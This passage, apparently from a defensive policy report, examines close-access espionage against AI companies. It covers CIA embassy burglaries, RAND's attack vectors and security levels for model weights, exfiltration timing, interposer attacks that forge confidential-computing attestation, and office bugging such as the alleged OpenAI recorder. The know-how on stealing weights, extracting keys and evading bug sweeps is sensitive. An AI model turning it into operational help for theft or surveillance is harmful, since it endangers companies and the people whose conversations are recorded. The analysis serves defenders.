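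The Shop chose people to suit the target. In a radio interview with WFSU (2012), Groat listed specialists in electronics, in safes and locks, and in "flaps and seals," which means opening and resealing envelopes and packages. The unit also had photographers, code experts and someone who could disable alarms. Unlike Gusev, its members traveled without diplomatic cover and could be imprisoned or executed.

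In June 1990, after months of planning, Groat led a team into a South Asian country's embassy in a Middle Eastern capital. A diplomat who was secretly working for the CIA was supposed to be the only person there, but a cleaner arrived, and the six officers sat in a car for about an hour until she left. Groat thought white people waiting in a car in daylight were too noticeable.

The diplomat let them in through the back door. Groat picked the lock of the code room and opened its safe within 15 minutes, having practiced on a similar model at home. His colleagues photographed the codebooks and one-time pads, which are lists of random numbers for encrypting messages, then resealed them and put them back. The team was inside for about two hours and flew out the next morning.

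The officers left no hardware for an inspector to find. The photographs could help the NSA read messages it was already intercepting from far away, so nobody had to return to collect anything. But once the embassy had used up the pages of its one-time pad, the CIA would need another break-in or another source.

Groat had wanted to inspect the building beforehand, but the agency told him it had no money for the trip, so he had to rely on the local CIA station, which had not expected the cleaner. An inside helper can open a door and report who is in the building, but cannot control who comes to work. Groat said the diplomat would have been killed if the team had been caught.

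A burglary the year before shows why a team needs to know what is inside before it breaks in. The CIA wanted a cipher machine from the East German embassy in Kathmandu because it and the NSA had three decades of East German messages that they could not read. It arranged a ceremony more than an hour outside the city and had all foreign diplomats invited, which gave the team about three hours. Groat and two colleagues carried out a whole safe, which made the theft obvious, but the machine wasn't in it.

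The Shop also installed devices. Groat took part in an operation to bug computers at an Asian country's embassy in Scandinavia. In September 1992, angry at his treatment after he complained about the 1990 mission, he sent three anonymous letters about the bugs to one of that country's ambassadors. The CIA got hold of at least one letter, but the bugs went silent, so another may have arrived. Federal prosecutors charged him with espionage in 1998 for tipping off two countries, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). He pleaded guilty to extortion instead, received a five-year sentence and confessed to writing the letters.

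### A suspected device on a ferry

An employee can get access without breaking in. On December 12, 2025, French police boarded the *Fantastic*, an Italian passenger ferry docked at the Mediterranean port of Sète, and detained two crew members, a Latvian and a Bulgarian. Italian authorities had warned that someone might have infected the ship's computers with a remote access tool, which lets a person control a computer from elsewhere. Prosecutors charged the Latvian and held him in custody. They released the Bulgarian without charge, according to CNews' *Il aurait pu diriger le navire à distance* (2025).

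The prosecutors were investigating an attack on a computer system in the interests of a foreign power. French news reports described a spy box hidden on board, but the prosecutors referred more loosely to a malicious device or program, so it is unclear whether this was a hardware implant or malware loaded from a drive.

Russia's role is also unproven. Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez said that foreign interference very often came from one country these days. Magyar Hírlap's *Kémeszközt fedeztek fel egy Franciaországba tartó olasz komphajón* (2025) reports that he confirmed he meant Russia when a journalist asked, but TRT World's *Malware on ferry triggers espionage alarm in France* reports that he declined to name a country. The Latvian's lawyer called talk of Russia superfluous and predicted that the case would prove less worrying than it first seemed. The ferry's owner, GNV, said it had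 found and stopped the attempt before it affected the company's systems.

If the accusation is correct, the operation needed no disguise, lock picker or cover story because a crew member already had access to the ship. Contractors and tenants can have the same advantage at a data center. Using someone with authorized access also leaves investigators with fewer suspects. French police had detained two crew members by the time they finished searching the ship, whereas the State Department had to consider years of unrecorded visitors.

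### Why collecting is often the riskiest part

| Operation | Preparation | People | Inside helper | How it ended or came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow cable tap | Several years | One officer on the sampling trip, with a decoy, then technical officers | None known | Probably betrayal by a former CIA officer |
| State Department bug | Unknown | At least an installer and an operator, possibly the same person | Unknown | The operator loitered outside |
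| Embassy code theft, 1990 | Months | Six officers, supported by the local CIA station | A diplomat | The embassy is not known to have noticed |
| Bugged embassy computers in Scandinavia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Letters from one of the burglars |
| Ferry at Sète | Unknown | One crew member charged | The suspect was himself an insider | The owner's discovery and an Italian tip |

A spy service can wait for a good day to install a device. It has less choice about when to collect from one, because tapes fill up, batteries run down and meetings happen on their own schedule. It may also have to go back many times. If each visit carries the same independent chance p of being caught, the chance of being caught at least once in n visits is

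P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each visit has a 2 percent risk of failure, weekly visits for a year carry about a 65 percent chance of at least one failure. This assumes a constant risk, but the real risk rises if the target's security staff start to recognize a face or car, and it jumps if they find the device, because they can then leave it in place and wait for the next visit.

Entry can still be the more dangerous step in a heavily guarded place. In 1960 the CIA sent three technicians to Havana on tourist passports to install listening devices in an embassy before its occupants moved in. According to Peake, somebody betrayed them, and they spent more than three years in a Cuban jail without admitting who they worked for.

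Betrayal also ended at least as many of the operations in the table as collection did. Better equipment does little to prevent betrayal, although a device that needs fewer visits can mean that fewer people know about it. A spy service can reduce visits by using a device that transmits its own data, as the KGB's typewriters did, and can avoid the break-in by altering equipment before delivery. But somebody usually still has to tend a receiver nearby. Gusev could use the bug without going back into the conference room, but he had to park near the room's window.

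## What close access could take from an AI data center

A spy in an AI data center might want the weights of a leading model, which can fill a terabyte or more. That is far more data than the speech Stanislav Gusev had to get out of the State Department. How much the spy could take depends on how close he gets to the machines and how fast he can move data out of the building.

### RAND's list of attacks

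*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. Five categories mainly concern software, passwords and the AI models themselves. The other four cover physical access, unusual routes to data and networks, supply chains, and the recruitment or coercion of people.

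The category for unusual routes has three vectors: crossing an air gap, eavesdropping or tapping wires, and reading side channels, which are physical by-products of a computation, such as power use or emanations. The physical category has seven: walking up to a server, leaving doctored devices for staff to plug in, reaching company devices outside the premises, defeating electronic locks and cameras, breaking into protected hardware, armed burglary, and seizing the building with soldiers. Interdiction belongs with the supply chain attacks.

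RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. It also included some newer methods, mostly attacks specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented considered likely. The list is therefore a good guide to what attackers can do, but it has little information about how often they do it.

### Five kinds of attacker

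RAND also sorts attacking operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time and money. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that could probably stop such an operation. The table uses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Each budget is the upper limit for a single operation.

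| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Typical examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, for days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months, or an insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
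| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state services | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

OC4 and OC5 attackers can also draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The GRU's trip to The Hague looks like an OC4 operation. The KGB's typewriter operation is harder to classify because nobody outside Russia knows what it cost.

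SL5 is cautiously defined as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND considered this level out of reach, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### How feasible the physical attacks are

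The experts rated each vector from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. Each rating estimates the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security, not against a guarded data center. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

RAND describes these ratings as a rough center of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND overruled experts when evidence contradicted them, for instance if they called an attack impossible for a group that had already carried it out.

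RAND thinks an intruder can often walk up to a server if its owner takes no exceptional precautions. The intruder might claim to have left something in the room, or arrive as a cleaner or repairman. RAND cites the keyboard bugs at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank as an example. If a building is easy to enter, a capable intelligence service can also hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself. Leaving doctored devices around is also fairly easy, and is likely to work unless the company bans unknown devices or sets its computers to reject them.

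Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware is much harder. RAND thinks capable states can do it, but that probably only organizations that carry out many physical attacks develop the skill. Air-gapped networks are also harder to enter than connected ones, though there is plenty of precedent. RAND cites a count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years, all probably the work of states.

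Armed burglary requires trained people, who are easier to trace to their sponsor if caught. Criminals have used it for ordinary theft. Robbers at one Chicago data facility overpowered the guard and took servers in the fourth break-in there in two years. Seizing a site with soldiers would not be difficult for a state, but it would have severe consequences for the state and would probably provoke retaliation. Soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

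Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled staff could leave these eight undefended without noticing.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and recruitment. Side channels were among the most disputed attack vectors. The experts also disagreed more about strong attackers than weak ones. The estimates are therefore least certain for close-access operations by capable states.

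RAND suspects its estimates are too low, because many national security experts told it that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts' claim is plausible, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the estimates against the cases behind them.

### Where the companies stand

Several later publications build on RAND's levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied them to algorithmic insights and listed 44 attack vectors, some of them new, such as surveillance from outside a building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites both RAND's report and the US government's standard for SCIFs, the accredited rooms where officials handle the most sensitive classified information.

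Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

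According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. The report adds that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

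A company that has committed to reaching SL3 may not have reached it. Even if every leading company had, a serious operation by a major state could still succeed, according to RAND's framework.

### How long it takes to send out a model

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and the company stores each in one byte, or eight bits. The whole file is then 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. The time it takes to send is

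t = 8 × N × b / r

N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes per weight, and r is the connection speed in bits per second. At 10 kilobits per second, the transfer takes 8 trillion ÷ 10,000 = 800 million seconds, or about 25 years.

The table compares the model with two smaller targets, a 256-bit encryption key (a common size) and the code for a training pipeline, the software that produces a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention pipelines with tens of thousands of lines, and the table assumes 50,000 lines of 40 characters each.

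| What the spy sends out | 1 bit a second | 10 kilobits a second | 1 megabit a second | 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model | About 250,000 years | 25 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| Training code | 6 months | 27 minutes | 16 seconds | Under a second |
| Encryption key | About 4 minutes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

The typewriter implants sent up to eight four-bit codes about every two seconds, or roughly 16 bits a second. At that rate, sending the model would take about 16,000 years, but sending the key would take 16 seconds.

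A modern implant using Wi-Fi could send many megabits a second over a short distance, which would reduce the 93 days to a few days or less. But it would have to transmit continuously to a nearby receiver. That would make it easier to detect than the typewriter bugs, which transmitted in short bursts.

A gigabit network connection can carry a terabyte out of the building in about two hours, but anyone watching the traffic could easily notice that much data leaving so quickly. For this reason, RAND treats the size of leading models as an advantage for defenders.

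A thief could halve the transfer time by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, though this might make the model slightly worse. He could also take only part of the model, though RAND considers it an open question whether that would be useful. But the largest models have more than a trillion weights, so stealing one would take longer than the table shows.

### Carrying it out instead

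The limit on transmission speed doesn't apply to someone who walks out with a storage device. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. If it can record a gigabyte a second, it fills up in about 17 minutes. If the thief then takes an hour to carry it to safety, he has moved the data at an average of about 1.7 gigabits a second, including copying time.

Getting to the data is difficult. The thief needs a machine that can read the weights, permission to copy them or a way around the controls, and a route past any search at the exit. An employee may have all of these, but a burglar usually has to arrange them during the break-in. Taking a server's drives would be quicker, but somebody would probably notice they were missing, and the weights on them may be encrypted.

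### Why keys are the better target

A company that encrypts its stored weights has to keep the keys somewhere its staff and software can use them. An implant that transmits data slowly could still capture a key, or a password that gives access to the files. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, because the weights are too large and the channel too slow. The attacks on AI chips have recovered a few hundred weights at most. But RAND considers side channels useful for stealing a key, and it cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment.

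A key is of little use without the encrypted file, which the thief has to get some other way, and the company may change the key in the meantime. So a close-access operation against an AI data center would probably be one part of a larger theft, as the GRU's capture of a login in Rio was.

Size doesn't protect algorithmic insights. A short document explaining a new training method would pass through a 10-kilobit-per-second link in seconds, and a thief who understood the method wouldn't need the file.

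### Attacks on confidential computing

Encrypting stored weights leaves a gap, because a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing narrows this gap by keeping data encrypted in the computer's memory. It also provides attestation, a signed proof that lets a remote party verify which software is running and on what kind of chip. A company can then release a decryption key only to machines that pass this check. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach in 2024, though RAND did not then consider it ready for everyday use.

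In 2025 researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on confidential computing. All three used an interposer, a small board placed between a memory module and its socket to observe or alter the signals. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail worked with DDR5, which the newest protected servers use.

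Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for under $1,000 from parts available secondhand. Earlier researchers had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server's memory and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a press report that the attack takes three minutes.

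The attack exploited a weakness in how the chips encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognize repeats. The researchers used these repeats to recover the secret key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, even though the server had passed Intel's check as fully up to date. They could then sign false proofs for computers with no protection. They also extracted a signing key from a protected program on AMD's newest server chips.

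Nvidia's version, which protects AI work on its graphics processors, relies partly on the protections in the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and made unprotected work on a graphics processor appear protected. They didn't read data from the graphics processor's own memory.

For an AI company, the false proof may matter more than anything the interposer reads directly. If the company releases weights to any machine that passes the check, an attacker would need to extract only a key from the building, and the company could then send the whole model to the attacker's machine over a fast connection. Nobody is known to have tried this against an AI company, and it would work only if the company accepted machines without checking where they were.

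The published tests also gave the attacker an advantage, because several of their targets were blockchain services, which let people join with computers they own and keep at home. A spy in a data center would have to open someone else's server, install the board without being seen, and take over the operating system. A technician with both physical and software access might manage this alone, but anyone else would probably need a hacker's help.

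Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues. SecurityWeek reports that the companies published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update.

The chipmakers had already warned that confidential computing does not fully protect against someone with physical access, and they expected the data center's operator to keep such people out. It can still stop a hacker, or a cloud company's administrator working at a keyboard. But a company that adopts it because it doesn't trust the people in the building is relying on protection the chipmakers do not claim to provide.

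### Who is allowed near the machines

Many people have a legitimate reason to approach a server. RAND points out that any maintenance job in the same room as a sensitive system gives a worker the opportunity to compromise it, even if the job has nothing to do with that system. Its examples include a mechanic who reportedly plugged a USB device into equipment at an Iranian nuclear site as part of the Stuxnet malware operation.

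Construction crews work in a data center before the servers arrive, and often before the guards and cameras do. They can reach spaces behind walls and under floors that later occupants seldom open. No public evidence shows that anyone has bugged an AI data center during construction, but the unfinished American embassy in Moscow shows how much a state can hide in a building if it controls the work. An owner who later suspects bugs may have to take the building apart to find them.

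Once the site is running, other tenants may have access too. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes "colocation," in which several companies rent space for their servers in one facility. An American company's racks can be inches from those of a Chinese company that must obey China's intelligence laws. Landlords seldom advertise who their other tenants are. Short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance, and servers are replaced so constantly that an extra worker attracts little attention.

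Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician who visits regularly could get around keycards, cameras and access logs, then hide a spying device nearby or replace a part with an altered one. They give no example of this happening in a shared data center, so their claim is only about what could happen. A neighboring tenant inches from a rack but outside its locked cage could perhaps place a receiver, but would have to get inside to fit an interposer.

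Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of global computing capacity, according to Shah and Feldman. The largest training runs probably take place outside colocation sites, since they can fill an entire site. The risk is greater when a company runs a finished model in many places to be close to its customers. Each site needs a copy of the weights, so a thief can choose the site with the weakest security.

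The risk is also greater abroad. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are building data centers across Southeast Asia, and American companies are looking for space in the same markets. Few buildings have spare room, so companies accept whatever space is available. American regulators have little authority there.

The United States has considered rules that would have addressed parts of this problem. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI models. A January 2025 rule would have required companies, among other things, to keep weights and other companies' data on separate servers. Shah and Feldman say both are effectively dead.

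The department also drafted a restriction on selling Chinese equipment for American data centers. Shah and Feldman write that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026, along with other limits on Chinese technology, to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earth metals. Shah is a former national security official at the Commerce Department, so she may know the subject well, but she is also defending her former department's approach.

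The equipment rule would have made it harder for China to alter products at the factory. It would not have covered data centers in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, or stopped a contractor from tampering with an American server after it was installed.

### The Gladstone report

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI, claimed that all top AI data centers were vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, by Perrigo in TIME, describes a redacted version of the firm's report. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who wrote the report, spent a year on the research. They and former US special forces members who specialized in cyberespionage visited a data center run by a major American technology company.

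Two of the most serious claims in one published account rest on conversations with unnamed national security officials and data center operators. One is that somebody attacked an American technology company's AI data center and stole intellectual property. The other is that an attack on a component at a similar site would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. The account doesn't identify the companies or attackers, or say whether anyone came near the buildings.

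A former OpenAI researcher, also unnamed, told the brothers about two weaknesses that could have let a state steal weights. Staff had allegedly reported one on the company's internal messaging system, where it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but they appeared outdated and did not reflect its current security. Unnamed researchers were also the source of the judgment that AI companies' security had improved somewhat but was still inadequate against states.

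Other claims do not depend on these interviews. Gladstone estimated that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The method is redacted, so readers can't assess the estimate. Readers can more easily check that China makes many of the parts data centers need. Gladstone predicted that China would delay replacements after an attack, which is a reasonable concern, but no such delay has been observed.

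Edouard Harris also warned that companies might not be able to secure sites already under construction well enough. This is his opinion, but it is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that securing facilities would take years.

The report is most useful as evidence that people who inspected at least one major site thought it was poorly protected, and only weak evidence that a state has already stolen from one. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already used hacking to reach Nvidia's intellectual property, and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable. His comment supports the general concern about theft, but his example was hacking rather than close access.

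### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no public case of a state using close access against an AI company. The theft that Gladstone described comes nearest, but neither the attacker nor the method is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions security breaches at leading AI companies and gives an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as its example. In September 2026, Shah and Feldman had good reason to cite a case of a spy in a shared data center if they knew of one, but they cited none.

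As with other close-access operations, the lack of public cases doesn't mean no state has tried. But if companies protect their weights less well than SL3 requires, an attacker may not need to send anyone to the building.

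## Close access to AI company offices, homes and travelers

On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that prosecutors say the device was in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes it as a $14 development board, a small programmable circuit board. The television presumably powered it, so it didn't need a battery.

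No court has tested the accusation against Alfozan, who is charged under a federal law on recordings and faces up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. A court filing describes his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. This contact suggests a possible motive but doesn't show that the Saudi government sent him.

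### Why an office is a different target

A data center holds model weights on racks of servers, and few of a company's researchers need to go there. In an office, people talk about their work, write on whiteboards and read code on laptops they take home. Their logins may give access to systems in the data center. The office also has neighbors within radio range, and visitors, cleaners and kitchen staff come and go.

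A company can protect its model weights from most close-access attacks on offices, homes and travelers by storing them only on servers, as RAND's security levels require from SL2 upward. As of May 2025, researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make SL5 possible for American AI companies.

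Algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, are harder to confine. Researchers have to discuss them to use them, and some fit in a few sentences.

A microphone is enough to steal secrets short enough to say aloud. At 16 kilobits a second, enough for clear speech, an eight-hour recording takes up about 58 megabytes. A year of working days takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is about 70 times larger, and a microphone would not capture the weights because nobody reads them aloud.

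Short insights can be as valuable as long ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

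A thief can run a stolen model as soon as he has its weights, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model he builds afterward, but only if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Training methods are therefore most useful to states and rival companies, though a criminal could sell them to either.

### What RAND adds for insights

RAND's report on insights adds six attack vectors to the 38 in its earlier report on weights, for a total of 44. The new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen or papers in person), leaks by former employees, elicitation (steering a friendly conversation toward information the other person should not share), and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

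The evidence for surveillance from outside varies in quality, and only the first of these three examples comes from a real investigation. In 1980, American drug agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street. A manufacturer claims a range of 150 meters for its directional microphone. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered speech from high-speed video of objects such as a bag of chips, which vibrated slightly as people spoke.

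RAND's example of surveillance from inside is a 2004 operation in East Timor, where Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices. They planted listening devices in the cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating over oil. A spy can also take over equipment already in a room. In 2018, researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron touch panels, then common in hotels and conference rooms, that could have let attackers turn them into covert monitoring devices.

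Shoulder surfing takes the least skill. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The study shows how exposed ordinary offices are, but "sensitive information" can include material far less valuable than a research secret.

The 20 experts RAND consulted were most concerned about spies who recruit or manipulate people, and about employees who reveal information in casual conversation. Three of the experts specialized in human operations and only one in radio attacks, so the ranking may partly reflect who took part. But the ranking fits the public cases. In January 2026, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for China, which he could do as an employee without a hidden microphone.

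### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and of the corresponding level for weights. The table shows some of the added measures that matter most for close access.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | In the office | At home and on the road |
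|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on computers and networks | The same software on laptops |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it | Encrypted, centrally managed devices |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, clear desks, blocked views through windows | No personal devices for AI research |
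| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Biometric doors, no Wi-Fi, soundproof rooms, radio monitoring, searches at exits | Remote work only from approved offices, strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities built to SCIF standards | No remote work, restricted travel, possibly housing on site |

The Alfozan case, if the accusation is true, shows a gap in this scheme. RAND counts insiders among the attackers ISL3 should stop, but the measures that look for hidden transmitters and unauthorized devices on the network first appear at ISL4. Neither measure would find a recorder that only stores sound. Soundproofing wouldn't help, because the microphone is already inside. A company at ISL3 would depend mainly on controlling who can be alone in the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using the levels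 as a checklist, though.

### From a hotel to a meeting room

The following scenario combines methods from separate cases. No public case combines all of them against an AI company.

Attackers on a hotel's Wi-Fi network can capture an engineer's password when the engineer logs in to company systems during a conference. Prosecutors say the GRU captured a Canadian official's login this way in Lausanne in 2016. Requiring a hardware security key as well would make the password useless on its own. The key is a small device that signs each login request together with the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page won't work on the real site.

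A key can't protect a laptop that attackers already control, because they can wait for the engineer to log in. Conferences give attackers several ways to infect a laptop. RAND cites a scientific meeting in Houston whose participants received mailed CDs that contained both the proceedings and malware. It also says that capable states can access devices left in hotel rooms, and that countries often access travelers' devices at airports under the guise of security inspections. The usual precaution is a separate travel laptop that has no research code or access to sensitive systems and that the company wipes after the trip.

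Next, the attackers try the password on the office Wi-Fi from a hacked computer in the neighboring building, as attackers did in Washington in 2022. They fail if the network also requires a certificate, a digital credential stored on each company device. In case they get in, no laptop on the network should be able to open the most sensitive code.

They could still look for calendars and travel plans, which show who will discuss what, and where. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives would probably meet Saudi ministers. A hacker with an employee's login might be able to ask the same questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI assistants can reveal information from files that a user is not allowed to open. A company therefore has to limit what the assistant can read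 for each user.

Finally, someone with a reason to be in the building can plant a recorder in a meeting room. Supposed renovation workers did this in East Timor, and an employee allegedly did it at OpenAI. Escorting visitors, keeping personal electronics out and inspecting the room before sensitive meetings make this harder. Requiring certificates to join the Wi-Fi helps again, because a recorder that can't join the network needs its own radio link or someone to collect it.

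Most of these controls are cheap, and many companies already use them. The meeting room is the hardest place to protect, and an insider can enter it without first compromising the hotel or the Wi-Fi.

An engineer's home has fewer defenses than an office or data center. It may have no guards or cameras, and the employer doesn't screen visitors. Senior staff can also be easy to locate. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that a Texas man traveled to San Francisco to kill an AI company's chief executive and threw a Molotov cocktail at a residence there in April 2026. Better locks at home help, but leaving sensitive work at the office is safer.

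### What a bug sweep can miss

TSCM teams inspect rooms for bugs by looking for radio signals, searching for hidden electronics, and taking apart furniture and fittings. A clean result means only that the team detected nothing that day. Routine inspections missed the bugged typewriters in Moscow and the bug in the State Department, both of which transmitted by radio.

How often a team comes matters as much as how good it is. Suppose it inspects a room every T days and has a chance d of finding a device each time. If somebody plants the device on a random day, it stays in place for an average of

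T × (1/d − 1/2) days.

If a team inspects every 90 days and always finds a hidden device, the device stays in place for an average of 45 days. If the team finds it only half the time, the average rises to 135 days. These figures assume that each inspection has the same independent chance of success, which is optimistic because a team that missed a device once may miss it again for the same reason. A recorder that someone brings in for a single meeting may never be there during an inspection.

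Permanent radio monitoring, which RAND lists at ISL4, covers the time between inspections, but it detects only devices that transmit. Its results are also harder to interpret in an office full of phones, laptops and wireless headphones than in a building that bans them.

Sweeps are even less useful against a meeting room's own equipment. A conferencing system normally has a microphone and sends sound over the network, so if a hacker takes it over, an inspector may find no extra part. The company has to keep the system's software secure or unplug the system for sensitive meetings.

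### What the companies have said

OpenAI's statements about office security are general. In 2025 it said its tighter rules were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a particular incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. After the arrest, a spokesperson said the company was among the most targeted organizations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job." OpenAI did find the recorder, but that doesn't show whether it has missed other devices.

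Most of the details come from the press. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* summarizes a July 2025 Financial Times report, which cited people close to OpenAI and described stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough vetting of staff. The controls included "information tenting," which limits each project to people with specific permission. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, while Futurism describes them around the offices. These articles seem to rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another.

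Mint's account of staff training also relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI reportedly tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff. In one training scenario, a stranger brings a child to a playground and asks an employee about their work. Anthropic and Google have reportedly given similar warnings.

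Former employees describe weaker protection. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV. This seems to conflict with tenting, unless the tents covered only a few projects or the complaints were mostly about earlier years. One person said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

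OpenAI and Anthropic have also been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Neither company appears to have said publicly how often it searches its offices for bugs, so outsiders can't tell whether the discovery at OpenAI resulted from good routine checks or luck.

### Slower research and harder hiring

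Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the drawback of compartments with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training method depends on it. Without compartments, she asks in a chat channel and gets the whole method. At ISL3 she gets a summary that leaves the method out, and at ISL4 two people have to approve the summary. At ISL5 she doesn't know whom to ask, so her request goes through an administrative office, and somebody brings the answer on a storage device. Each higher level limits what a thief could learn by compromising her account, but it also limits what Dr. Chen learns, and she might have noticed something useful in the full method.

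RAND's experts agreed that high security would be costly but disagreed about whether it was worth it. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Each group may be judging by the attacks it has seen. Intelligence officers have seen more close-access attacks, though they can't publish most of their evidence.

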